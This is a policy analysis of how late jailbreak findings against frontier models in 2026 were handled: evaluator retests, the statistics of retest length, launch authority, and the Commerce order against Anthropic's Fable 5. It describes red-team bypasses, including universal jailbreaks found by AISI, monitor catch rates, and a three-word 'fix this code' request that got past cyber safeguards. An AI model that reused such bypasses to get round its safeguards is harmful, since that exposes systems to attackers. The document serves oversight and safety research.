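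OpenAI had therefore made a fix, but the evaluator that found the problem had not verified it. Even an honest and competent developer can be wrong about its own fix, because its engineers tend to test for the attack they were trying to stop. An outside expert who has just broken the system will try other attacks.

OpenAI had also run separate campaigns in which outside experts tried to get past the cyber safeguards, and it reports that the final version blocked all the serious jailbreaks it had verified from them. But that result doesn't cover AISI's jailbreak, which the system card describes separately. OpenAI probably tried AISI's attack on the new safeguards too, but the card doesn't give a result.

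*GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, argued that the public had only "OpenAI's word" that the model was safe to release. It also acknowledged that the new safeguards might be strong and that OpenAI's monitoring of accounts provided some extra protection. This assessment seems fair, because the failed retest left the public with much weaker evidence that the fix was good, without showing that it was bad.

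### GPT-5.6: a new jailbreak in every round

AISI did get to retest GPT-5.6. After each round, OpenAI improved the system in response to AISI's universal jailbreaks, and in the next round AISI jailbroke it again, often within hours. Some of the jailbreaks worked on long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, and the model seemed to keep its full abilities while jailbroken.

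OpenAI said that by launch it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks" that AISI had reported. As AISI warned, this leaves room for similar ones. *AISN #77*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, used less careful wording, reporting that OpenAI said it had addressed the jailbreaks before the public release.

In the same system card, OpenAI states that it mitigated all the findings from four private testing organisations before launch. They had access from June 3, and OpenAI worked through their results for more than a month. The card doesn't say the same about AISI's findings, and doesn't describe a final round in which AISI tried and failed to break the safeguards. Most likely, OpenAI blocked the attacks it knew about and launched expecting that people would find others.

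This is less reckless than it may sound, because AISI could see how the safety monitor was reasoning and which messages the classifiers had flagged, and an ordinary attacker can't. What took AISI hours could take a criminal days or weeks, and the criminal risks losing the account with each failed attempt. OpenAI argues that some universal jailbreaks will probably exist for any model, and that the aim is to make them slow and expensive to find. It used over 700,000 hours of GPU time to search for them automatically, equivalent to running one chip for about 80 years.

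Still, OpenAI's figures help explain why AISI kept succeeding. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the monitoring system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases but only 80.6% of the cyber ones. If about one in five hard cyber cases gets past the monitor, a patient expert has many chances to get through, and fixing individual jailbreaks won't change that quickly.

### How long a retest needs to be

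Suppose AISI had received a working copy of GPT-5.5's final version and failed to break it in an afternoon. The fix might have worked, or AISI might not have tried for long enough.

A simple calculation helps distinguish the two. Assume that the fix did nothing, that experts take six hours on average to break the unfixed system, and that they are equally likely to succeed in any hour, however long they have been trying. The chance that the system survives *t* hours of attack is then *e*^(−*t*/6), where *e* is about 2.718.

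| Hours of retesting | Chance that an unfixed system survives |
|---|---|
| 2 | 72% |
| 6 | 37% |
| 12 | 14% |
| 18 | 5% |
| 24 | 2% |

If AISI attacked for another six hours and found nothing, that would be weak evidence that the fix worked, because a useless fix would pass the same test more than a third of the time. To bring that chance down to 5%, AISI would need about 18 hours, three times the average. That is a little over two working days for one expert, or six hours for three experts if they worked independently and tried different things.

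The assumptions are generous. An expert who has already broken the system once knows where it is weak and might break an unfixed version much faster the second time, in which case a shorter retest would be enough. On the other hand, experts may try their best ideas first and then run out. The chance of success would then fall each hour, and the last 12 hours of an 18-hour retest would reveal less than the table suggests.

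The six-hour average is an even bigger problem because it comes from a single jailbreak, which AISI might have found unusually quickly or slowly. Even if the rest of the model is right, the true average could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 237 hours (a 95% confidence interval). The retest needed to reach the 5% level could then take anywhere from five hours to about 710 hours, or nearly 18 working weeks for one person. Four jailbreaks that averaged six hours would narrow the range for the true average to between about 3 and 22 hours. Evaluators could therefore make retests much easier to plan by recording how long each jailbreak took, including those found in later rounds.

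Times from other models are a poor substitute. Davies reported jailbreak times from 10 minutes to seven hours, depending on the model and the subject. The same formula gives retest times from half an hour to 21 hours.

The 5% is the chance that a useless fix would survive the retest. The chance that a surviving fix is useless can be higher. If 80 of 100 late fixes don't work and 20 work perfectly, about 4 of the bad ones and all 20 good ones will survive 18 hours of testing, so about one in six survivors is still broken. The 80 is made up, but AISI broke GPT-5.6 in every round, so it would be unwise to assume that most first attempts at a fix succeed.

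Fixes are rarely perfect. Suppose a new classifier makes the system ten times harder to break, raising the average time to break it from six hours to 60. That would be a big improvement, but AISI would still break the system about a quarter of the time in an 18-hour retest. Reporting how long the retest lasted and how long any new jailbreak took is therefore more useful than reporting only whether the system passed.

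A single retest of this length can fit into a tight schedule, but several rounds of repair are harder to fit in. If each round takes three working days to change the safeguards and two to test them, a finding made ten working days before launch leaves time for two rounds, and one made four days before leaves time for none. The developer can save a day or two by giving the evaluator a correctly configured copy as soon as the fix is ready, which didn't happen with GPT-5.5.

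The evaluator also needs access to the model to verify a fix, however much time is left before the launch. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models.

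## Who decides whether the launch goes ahead

When reports spread in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic would withhold their new models from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the institute had no legal power to demand access. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on December 1, covers tests of both models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so OpenAI did provide access at some point. That was OpenAI's choice, as most other decisions about a launch formally are. But US officials took over an important one in the summer of 2026, when they approved the companies that could use GPT-5.6.

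### Seven separate rights

A launch involves several decisions, and different people can have the authority to make each one.

| Right | Who holds it on paper | Who has used it |
|---|---|---|
| To test the model | Evaluators, under agreements that developers choose to sign | CAISI and AISI |
| To be told about a risky model before launch | US officials, if the developer takes part in the voluntary framework | The White House, which OpenAI told about GPT-6 Astra |
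| To advise on the risks | Anyone the developer agrees to hear from | CAISI, AISI and private testers |
| To delay the launch | The developer | OpenAI, for GPT-6 Astra |
| To restrict who can use the model | The developer, which can choose partners together with US officials | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google; US officials, for GPT-5.6 |
| To block the launch | No US or British evaluator; the European Commission has some power over sales in the EU | No known case |
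| To withdraw the model | The developer; the US Commerce Department can force its hand through export controls | Anthropic, after a Commerce Department order in June 2026 |

CAISI and AISI can test and advise because developers have agreed to it, but they can't delay, restrict or block a launch, or withdraw a model. The people who know most about a late finding therefore have very little formal say in what happens next.

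The NSA director has the authority to designate covered frontier models. Ropes & Gray point out that this gives the final decision on designation to the head of an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. But a designation doesn't delay a launch; it only makes the model eligible for early government access, if the developer takes part.

It is also unclear who runs the framework from day to day. Gao's *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会* (2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported in August that the White House had not put any single department or official in charge, and that the national cyber director, the Treasury secretary and the commerce secretary were leading the work together. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that companies that attended the White House briefing still wanted to know how long a review would take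 and who would review their models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that officials showed them the final document but didn't let them scan or photograph it, so they were essentially relying on memory. A company that learned of a jailbreak three days before launch might not have known which official to contact.

### Who signs off inside the company

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), staff wrote an internal report on the model's safeguards, the company's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership then determined that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. Under the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI adopted in April 2025, leadership makes the final decision and the board of directors can reverse it.

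Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and another executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decided together whether to launch a model. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework left the decision to internal governance bodies, which had to be satisfied with the model's safety case before a general release. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk is acceptable.

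At all three companies, insiders decided whether to launch. An evaluator's finding was evidence for them to consider, but none of these 2025 frameworks gave an outside evaluator a veto. In September 2026, OpenAI made a more specific promise to use a round-the-clock rapid-response programme to "investigate and address new findings" about jailbreaks. This commitment is useful, but OpenAI could keep it by launching on schedule and fixing the jailbreak a week later.

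Outsiders often can't tell from a company's framework who makes the final decision or who can veto it, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The paper scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic had the highest, at 34%. The paper found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" about major steps like pausing development. Only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

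These scores measure what companies have written down, so a company could behave better or worse than its framework suggests. The missing details matter most when only a few days are left before launch. If the head of safety wants to wait and the head of product doesn't, a framework that doesn't say who decides does little to settle the disagreement.

Anthropic once made a firmer commitment, promising to pause training of powerful models if their abilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing in its revised policy that one developer pausing while others carried on without strong protections "could result in a world that is less safe".

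This argument has some force when a pause might last many months, because less careful rivals could overtake the company that stopped. It is much weaker when a launch slips by a week or two while engineers fix a jailbreak. OpenAI delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 by 13 days and was still one of the leading developers afterwards. Anthropic may therefore still act on a late finding, but its change makes the response to a very serious one depend more on the company's judgement at the time, including its judgement about what competitors are doing. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, which could weaken everyone's standards together.

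### GPT-5.6: the request from the White House

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before the model's planned release, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had meetings at the White House in early June. Two White House offices, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and that of the national cyber director, then asked the company to limit the release to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

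On Wednesday, June 24, Altman told OpenAI's staff about the limited release and discussed the model with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. According to Axios' source, Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it. On Thursday, Altman wrote in a memo to staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", The Information reported. He hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later.

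The preview began on Friday, June 26, with about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reports that OpenAI had known it might have to stagger the release but hadn't expected the government to approve each customer. In its public announcement, which was milder than Altman's memo, OpenAI said only that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government".

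Under the executive order of June 2, developers "collaborate with" the government to select trusted partners. That gives officials more say than being told who the partners are, but less than choosing them outright. If Altman's memo was accurate, officials had more control over GPT-5.6 than the order provides for, and they had it more than a month before the framework was ready.

OpenAI complied but objected publicly, writing that a process like this shouldn't become "the long-term default". It argued that the restrictions kept the best tools from users, businesses, partners abroad and people who defend computer systems. It accepted them as a short-term step because it thought this was the best route to a wide release within weeks.

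OpenAI's strongest point is about defenders. A model that is good at finding vulnerabilities helps defenders only if they can use it, and 20 companies look after a tiny share of the world's software. But the restriction lasted less than two weeks, and OpenAI and its testers kept looking for jailbreaks during that time, so it probably did modest harm. The harm would be much greater if every new model went through the same process with no fixed end date.

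### GPT-5.6: the "green light"

CAISI ran further tests during the preview. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer officials' questions. On Tuesday, July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had approved a broad launch. Late that night, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 would be available to everyone on Thursday, July 9.

The White House rejected this description. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*. The official added that decisions about a release's timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies", and that any testing or meetings with government experts were voluntary.

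Legally, the decision seems to have been OpenAI's. The White House had made a request, and nothing public suggests that OpenAI would have broken a law by launching to everyone on June 26. But in practice OpenAI deferred to officials. It wanted a broad launch but launched narrowly when they asked it to, then launched broadly within two days of hearing that they were satisfied.

OpenAI went along with it knowing the government had other ways to stop a release. Earlier in June, the Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic's two most powerful models off the market. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Gao that the White House was running a system of "soft compliance". In Ji's view, the programme is voluntary in name, but a company can't refuse once the White House decides its model is a national security risk.

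OpenAI also had reasons to cooperate other than fear. It was helping the administration design the framework, and accepting a short delay was a fairly easy way to stay on good terms. Because OpenAI complied, we can't tell from this case which reason mattered more, or what would have happened if it had refused.

The June White House order would have given OpenAI little protection in court. It contains a provision against mandatory licensing, but under Section 5 the order gives nobody a right they can enforce against the government. If officials behave as though a company needs their approval, the company can complain that this contradicts the order, but it would need some other law to sue under.

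### Whether a finding lay behind the request

The request has not been publicly tied to a specific problem in GPT-5.6. Axios' source said the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, meaning it was comparable to Anthropic's strongest cyber model. Officials wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate for that capability.

AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round of its testing, and officials in Washington may have known about them, since the two governments' evaluators work closely together. But nobody has publicly linked those jailbreaks to the request, and CAISI has not published any findings on GPT-5.6 that would explain it. The most likely explanation, given by Axios' source, is that the model's general level of ability worried officials.

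If an evaluator reports a jailbreak, the developer can reproduce it, fix it and ask for a retest. But if officials are worried because the model is very capable, the developer has nothing specific to fix and has to keep answering questions until the officials are satisfied. OpenAI's experts spent part of the preview answering such questions.

A finding could still have changed the outcome. When the preview began, OpenAI said the government supported its plan for a wider launch soon, barring any concerns in the additional testing period. This is the closest thing on public record to a rule for late findings in the United States, but it was an informal understanding about one model. It didn't specify how serious a concern had to be, or who would decide that OpenAI had dealt with it.

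### How later releases went

GPT-6 Astra was much more dangerous than GPT-5.6, which hadn't managed a complete browser attack in OpenAI's tests. Astra built a working attack on a widely used browser in 29 hours without expert guidance. The version it attacked lacked some of the protections in the official release, so OpenAI asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours.

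There is no public sign that the government asked OpenAI to restrict Astra. OpenAI chose to delay the release. On August 7, after running its own evaluations, it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities and would expand its testing and security before any release. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans to delay. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, just under four weeks after the announcement.

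OpenAI also kept to its plan to give only a small group of testers the most advanced cyber abilities at first, and the public version refuses to develop advanced attacks. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that this would prevent some legitimate work to fix vulnerabilities. It had complained that the government's restrictions on GPT-5.6 had the same effect.

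Officials publicly restricted the weaker model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the stronger one, Astra. One possible explanation is that the framework existed by August, so any government review of Astra could have taken place in private. Another is that OpenAI had already done most of what officials would have asked for. Astra also had better safeguards, refusing 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. All three factors may have contributed, but there isn't enough public evidence to tell how much each one mattered.

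Anthropic and Google released models in the same week and also reserved the strongest cyber abilities for approved users. *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (Tauschek and Wong, 2026) reports that Anthropic made Claude Fable 5.1 generally available but limited Mythos 5.1, which has fewer restrictions, to approved users in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Google offered a cyber version of Gemini 3.8 Flash only to approved governments, operators of critical infrastructure and software maintainers.

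When a problem turns up late, a developer that has split a release this way can launch either the restricted or the public version and hold back the other. But Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. A good enough jailbreak of Fable 5.1 would give the public much of what Anthropic meant to reserve for Mythos users, so a problem with Fable 5.1's safeguards is still a reason to delay the public launch.

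OpenAI delayed another launch later in September, holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own researchers' concerns. There is no public report of officials restricting Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, which came out in the autumn, though they may have made requests privately. In the publicly known cases after GPT-5.6, the companies made the decisions, and their own tests prompted the delays.

### Who CAISI answers to

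Formally, the head of CAISI reports to the director of NIST, who reports to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. But the White House has become much more involved. Around April 2026, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarised a report in The Information. They were Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. By October, the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

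Two former officials said in November that staff were reporting informally to a White House office, which suggests the same thing. But they spoke anonymously, and the ABC News story didn't describe a formal transfer of authority.

Kratsios and Cairncross run the two offices that asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. If the testers report to them, the same people will receive findings and decide whether to pressure the company. This could help when a launch is two days away, because a worrying result could reach someone with influence within hours. Some people quoted by ABC News also hoped that being closer to the president would bring the centre more prominence and money.

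Critics worry that politics could affect the centre's judgements and that officials might soften or suppress its findings to suit the industry. An administration in a dispute with a company might also want its testers to exaggerate a minor jailbreak. There is no public evidence that either has happened, but outsiders would find it hard to notice because the centre has stopped publishing its evaluations. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports while they put the June order into effect, and that people inside the White House were fighting over who should review the most powerful models.

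AISI is also part of a government department, so it isn't fully independent of ministers. The difference is that British ministers haven't publicly asked a developer to restrict a model based on AISI's work. An evaluator can report bad news more easily when its bosses don't have to decide what to do about it.

### The laws around the voluntary regime

Some binding laws do apply to these launches, although none of them was written around CAISI's or AISI's tests.

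California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, which must also cover how they use models internally. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

Suppose a developer has promised not to release a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, the standard that OpenAI applied to Astra. CAISI reports a universal jailbreak three days before the launch. The developer's leaders discuss it, conclude that account monitoring would catch most attackers, and launch on time. They have probably kept their promise, because it only required them to judge whether the safeguards were sufficient. The same launch would clearly violate a framework that ruled out any launch while a government evaluator had a working universal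 jailbreak.

The strength of SB 53 therefore depends on what companies choose to promise, and they can change their promises, as Anthropic did in February 2026. A $1 million fine is also small compared with the revenue from a major model, so a company determined to launch might risk it.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, will similarly require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Congress could weaken both state laws. A bipartisan draft bill would create a federal framework and temporarily override certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury's analysis of the June order.

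The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks that could cause serious harm on a large scale. One way to show compliance is to sign the EU's Code of Practice, which requires developers to give their safety frameworks to the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models.

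The Commission can also evaluate a model itself. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can ask the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. It can fine a developer that doesn't comply. Under the Act's original timetable, these powers took effect on August 2, 2026.

This is the closest any of the three laws comes to requiring a developer to act on an official evaluator's finding, but the evaluator has to be the Commission or an expert working for it. A jailbreak that CAISI or AISI reported would be good evidence that the developer still had a risk to reduce, but it wouldn't by itself trigger a duty to delay. The Commission would have to learn about the jailbreak and act within days to affect the launch. Even then, its decision would apply only in the EU, and the developer could launch in the United States on the planned date.

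## How a disagreement turns into a government order

A developer may think a finding is minor when the government thinks it is serious. If the testers and the company's engineers can't agree, either side can escalate the dispute to someone more senior. In the United States, escalation can involve up to five steps.

| Step | What can happen | Public rules |
|---|---|---|
| Test team | Evaluators report the finding, and engineers try to reproduce and fix it | NIST mentions feedback to developers, but not what follows if a developer rejects it |
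| Company executives | They decide whether to fix the problem, delay or launch | Some companies' safety policies name who decides |
| Agency heads | They press the company to act | The June order lets the NSA's director designate a covered model, but has no procedure for disputes about findings |
| White House | Officials ask the company to restrict or withdraw the model | None |
| Legal order | The Commerce Department requires a licence before foreigners can use the model | Export control regulations |

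The public rules are least detailed on the steps between a disagreement and an order. They don't specify when an agency head should call a chief executive, or what evidence the White House needs before it asks a company to withdraw a model. The White House's unpublished framework may cover this.

In June 2026, a dispute over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led to a legal order. The finding came just after the launch, from Amazon rather than a government tester. The dispute is still the best available guide to how one over a late pre-launch finding could go, because many of the same officials would probably be involved and could use the same legal power before a launch.

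### Testing before the launch

In April, Anthropic shared its first Mythos model with a limited group, warning that the model was too good at finding software flaws to distribute widely. On Tuesday, June 9, the company released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners, and Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, went to the public.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards in the weeks before the launch. Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, and repeated this on June 30. CNAS says that AISI found a jailbreak, so either that jailbreak unlocked too few tasks to count as universal or the two accounts conflict.

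An anonymous source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified officials about the launch several times and that they did not object. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, a Financial Times story, cites anonymous people close to the matter who said that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable 5 and approved it for launch days earlier. CAISI has no formal power to approve a model, so "approved" may mean only that the testers saw no reason to delay.

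Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House says it first threatened Anthropic with export controls around the start of June, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos.

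### From Amazon's report to the Commerce letter

Bloomberg published the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. Most of what is known about the 24 hours before the letter comes from unnamed people, many of them close to one side or the other.

Amazon, which has invested $13 billion in Anthropic, showed its findings to Anthropic first, according to the Irish Times. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites sources who say Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday, June 11. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon has said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks.

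It isn't clear why Amazon was testing Fable 5. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). If so, Amazon was acting as a sort of unofficial government tester.

On Friday morning, officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, one of them told Axios. A source at Anthropic said the company got a phone call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Cai and Haslett's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a Politico story based on anonymous officials' accounts, describes tense calls between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amodei argued that the jailbreak was narrow,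 and Bessent reportedly told him he was making a bad decision.

The two sides disagree about whether Amodei was available. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an official says the company claimed he was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic denies there was a retreat and says executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

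The 90 minutes would have run out at about 2:30 p.m. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received the letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The company now needed a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., roughly a day after Amazon's first calls.

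This order was a poor way to address a jailbreak. If Anthropic had been able to check nationalities, it could have kept offering Fable 5 to American citizens and permanent residents, including criminals, while security teams in allied countries lost access. Helen Toner, the head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the Financial Times that export control was "very poorly suited" to what officials were trying to do.

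The export limits would make more sense if officials were mainly worried about China. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter, who said the limits were partly a response to suspected access to Mythos by a China-linked group. But Anthropic says the White House didn't mention Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak, and the government has published no evidence of such access.

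### Whether Anthropic refused to fix the flaw

The day after the order, David Sacks, a White House adviser and former AI czar, gave the administration's side on X. He wrote that a trusted partner had found a way to bypass the guardrails that separated Fable 5 from Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities. By his account, the administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and when he refused, it "reluctantly" imposed the controls. Sacks disputed that the jailbreak was minor, arguing that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious by any definition.

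Sacks is one of the few people who have given a named account of the dispute. But Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* quotes the start of his post, where he says the account is what he believes after talking with people inside and outside government. He doesn't claim to have been on the calls.

Anthropic said on June 12 that it had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak, and that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It had reviewed a report it believed was behind the order, and considered the results harmless or minor. It therefore objected to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and argued that the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything.

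Both sides agree that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model and that the company didn't do so until it received a legal order. They disagree about whether officials also offered it the chance to fix the flaw. This disagreement may not matter much. Security experts told the Financial Times that such a fix would take weeks, so Anthropic could have met the 90-minute deadline only by withdrawing the model.

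Anthropic could have paused Fable 5 for the weekend while both sides studied the report. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. With hindsight, a weekend pause would have been much less disruptive than losing both models for more than two weeks. But it was reasonable for Anthropic to want to see the evidence before it shut down a major product.

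### How serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic privately showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who helped write the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities. She describes the report in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers asked Fable 5 for a security review of open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused, but when they asked it to "fix this code", it did. It took them several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

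Moussouris doesn't consider this a bypass, because defenders make the same request every day. Anthropic accepts that Amazon bypassed the safeguards, but says it had blocked this borderline behaviour as a precaution. In one case, the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

After the order, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested could also produce the exploit demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. These are Anthropic's results, and the government hasn't published its own.

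By Anthropic's four severity criteria, this means the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is only informational. Officials insisted the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities. Their best argument is probably that Amazon used fairly easy targets. If someone had asked Fable 5 to "fix" the code of a well-defended browser, it might have found flaws that weaker models would miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but repeating Amazon's examples on weaker models isn't enough to show that.

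The other three criteria give a mixed picture:

- Breadth looks fairly low. The request could work on many programs, but Amazon's examples involved finding and testing flaws, not breaking into networks or writing malware.
- Ease of weaponization is somewhere in the middle, because the prompt was only three words long but the researchers had to do several steps by hand.
- Discoverability is high in practice. Amazon reported the technique privately, but any programmer might type the same words by accident.

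So an assessor who gave the jailbreak even a small score for capability gain could end up with a moderate total. Anthropic also published its criteria after the dispute, when it already knew how this case would score, so a low rating on them doesn't independently confirm that the company was right. The overall evidence still favours Anthropic on the specific report, because officials have never published an example of a harmful task that the jailbreak enabled and that other models couldn't do.

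### What the fix achieved

Amazon's technique still gets past the new classifier in fewer than 1% of cases, and Anthropic says the answers in those cases may lack the detail an attacker needs. That figure covers only Amazon's technique, not reworded versions of it.

When the classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice and the request goes to Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws, so the fix did little to stop an attacker from getting the results in Amazon's report. It would matter more if Fable 5 outperformed Opus 4.8 on harder code. Moussouris had warned before the fix that any attempt to block this behaviour would make the model worse for defenders, and the new classifier does raise more false alarms in everyday coding.

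Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI hasn't published this view. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the government's testers thought highly of the safeguards that had led officials to take Fable 5 offline.

It is also unclear whether CAISI examined Amazon's technique before Lutnick sent the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that when members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models. He declined to confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House.

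### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic flew senior technical staff to Washington that weekend and spoke to officials every day. Its co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick, while Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. The list had more than 100 organisations, all in the United States, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Earlier that month, about 200 firms had access to Mythos. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

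Fable 5 stayed offline, even though it had the stronger safeguards. A plausible reason is that officials could vet a hundred organisations but not the general public. On June 29, the Pentagon and the NSA still hadn't signed off on Fable 5, according to Capacity's *Fable5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance on Anthropic* (2026). Lutnick withdrew all the controls the next day, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

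Lutnick said publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. About a week later, a White House official denied that OpenAI needed anyone's permission to release GPT-5.6.

Lutnick's letter of June 30 came with conditions. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or if Anthropic "fail[ed] to adhere to its commitments", Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters.

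Anthropic announced its own version of the commitments the same day:

1. It would give government partners expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign staff to help with the tests.
2. It would investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify officials and share the new safeguards for independent testing.
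3. It would set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing.
4. It would work towards a shared, voluntary standard for the industry.

The first commitment matters most for a late finding, because it gives evaluators time with the safeguards as well as the model. But Anthropic didn't promise to delay a launch if the evaluators found a problem, or to wait until they had checked the fix. It also called the industry standard voluntary, although Lutnick's letter meant the company could lose its models again if it broke its promises to the government.

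### The legal basis for the order

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends to tell a particular company that it needs an export licence. The department doesn't have to consult the public first. Kessler said that other departments don't have to approve these letters, and that this one did not go through interagency review.

The department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter unprecedented in breadth because it applied to foreign nationals everywhere.

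The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

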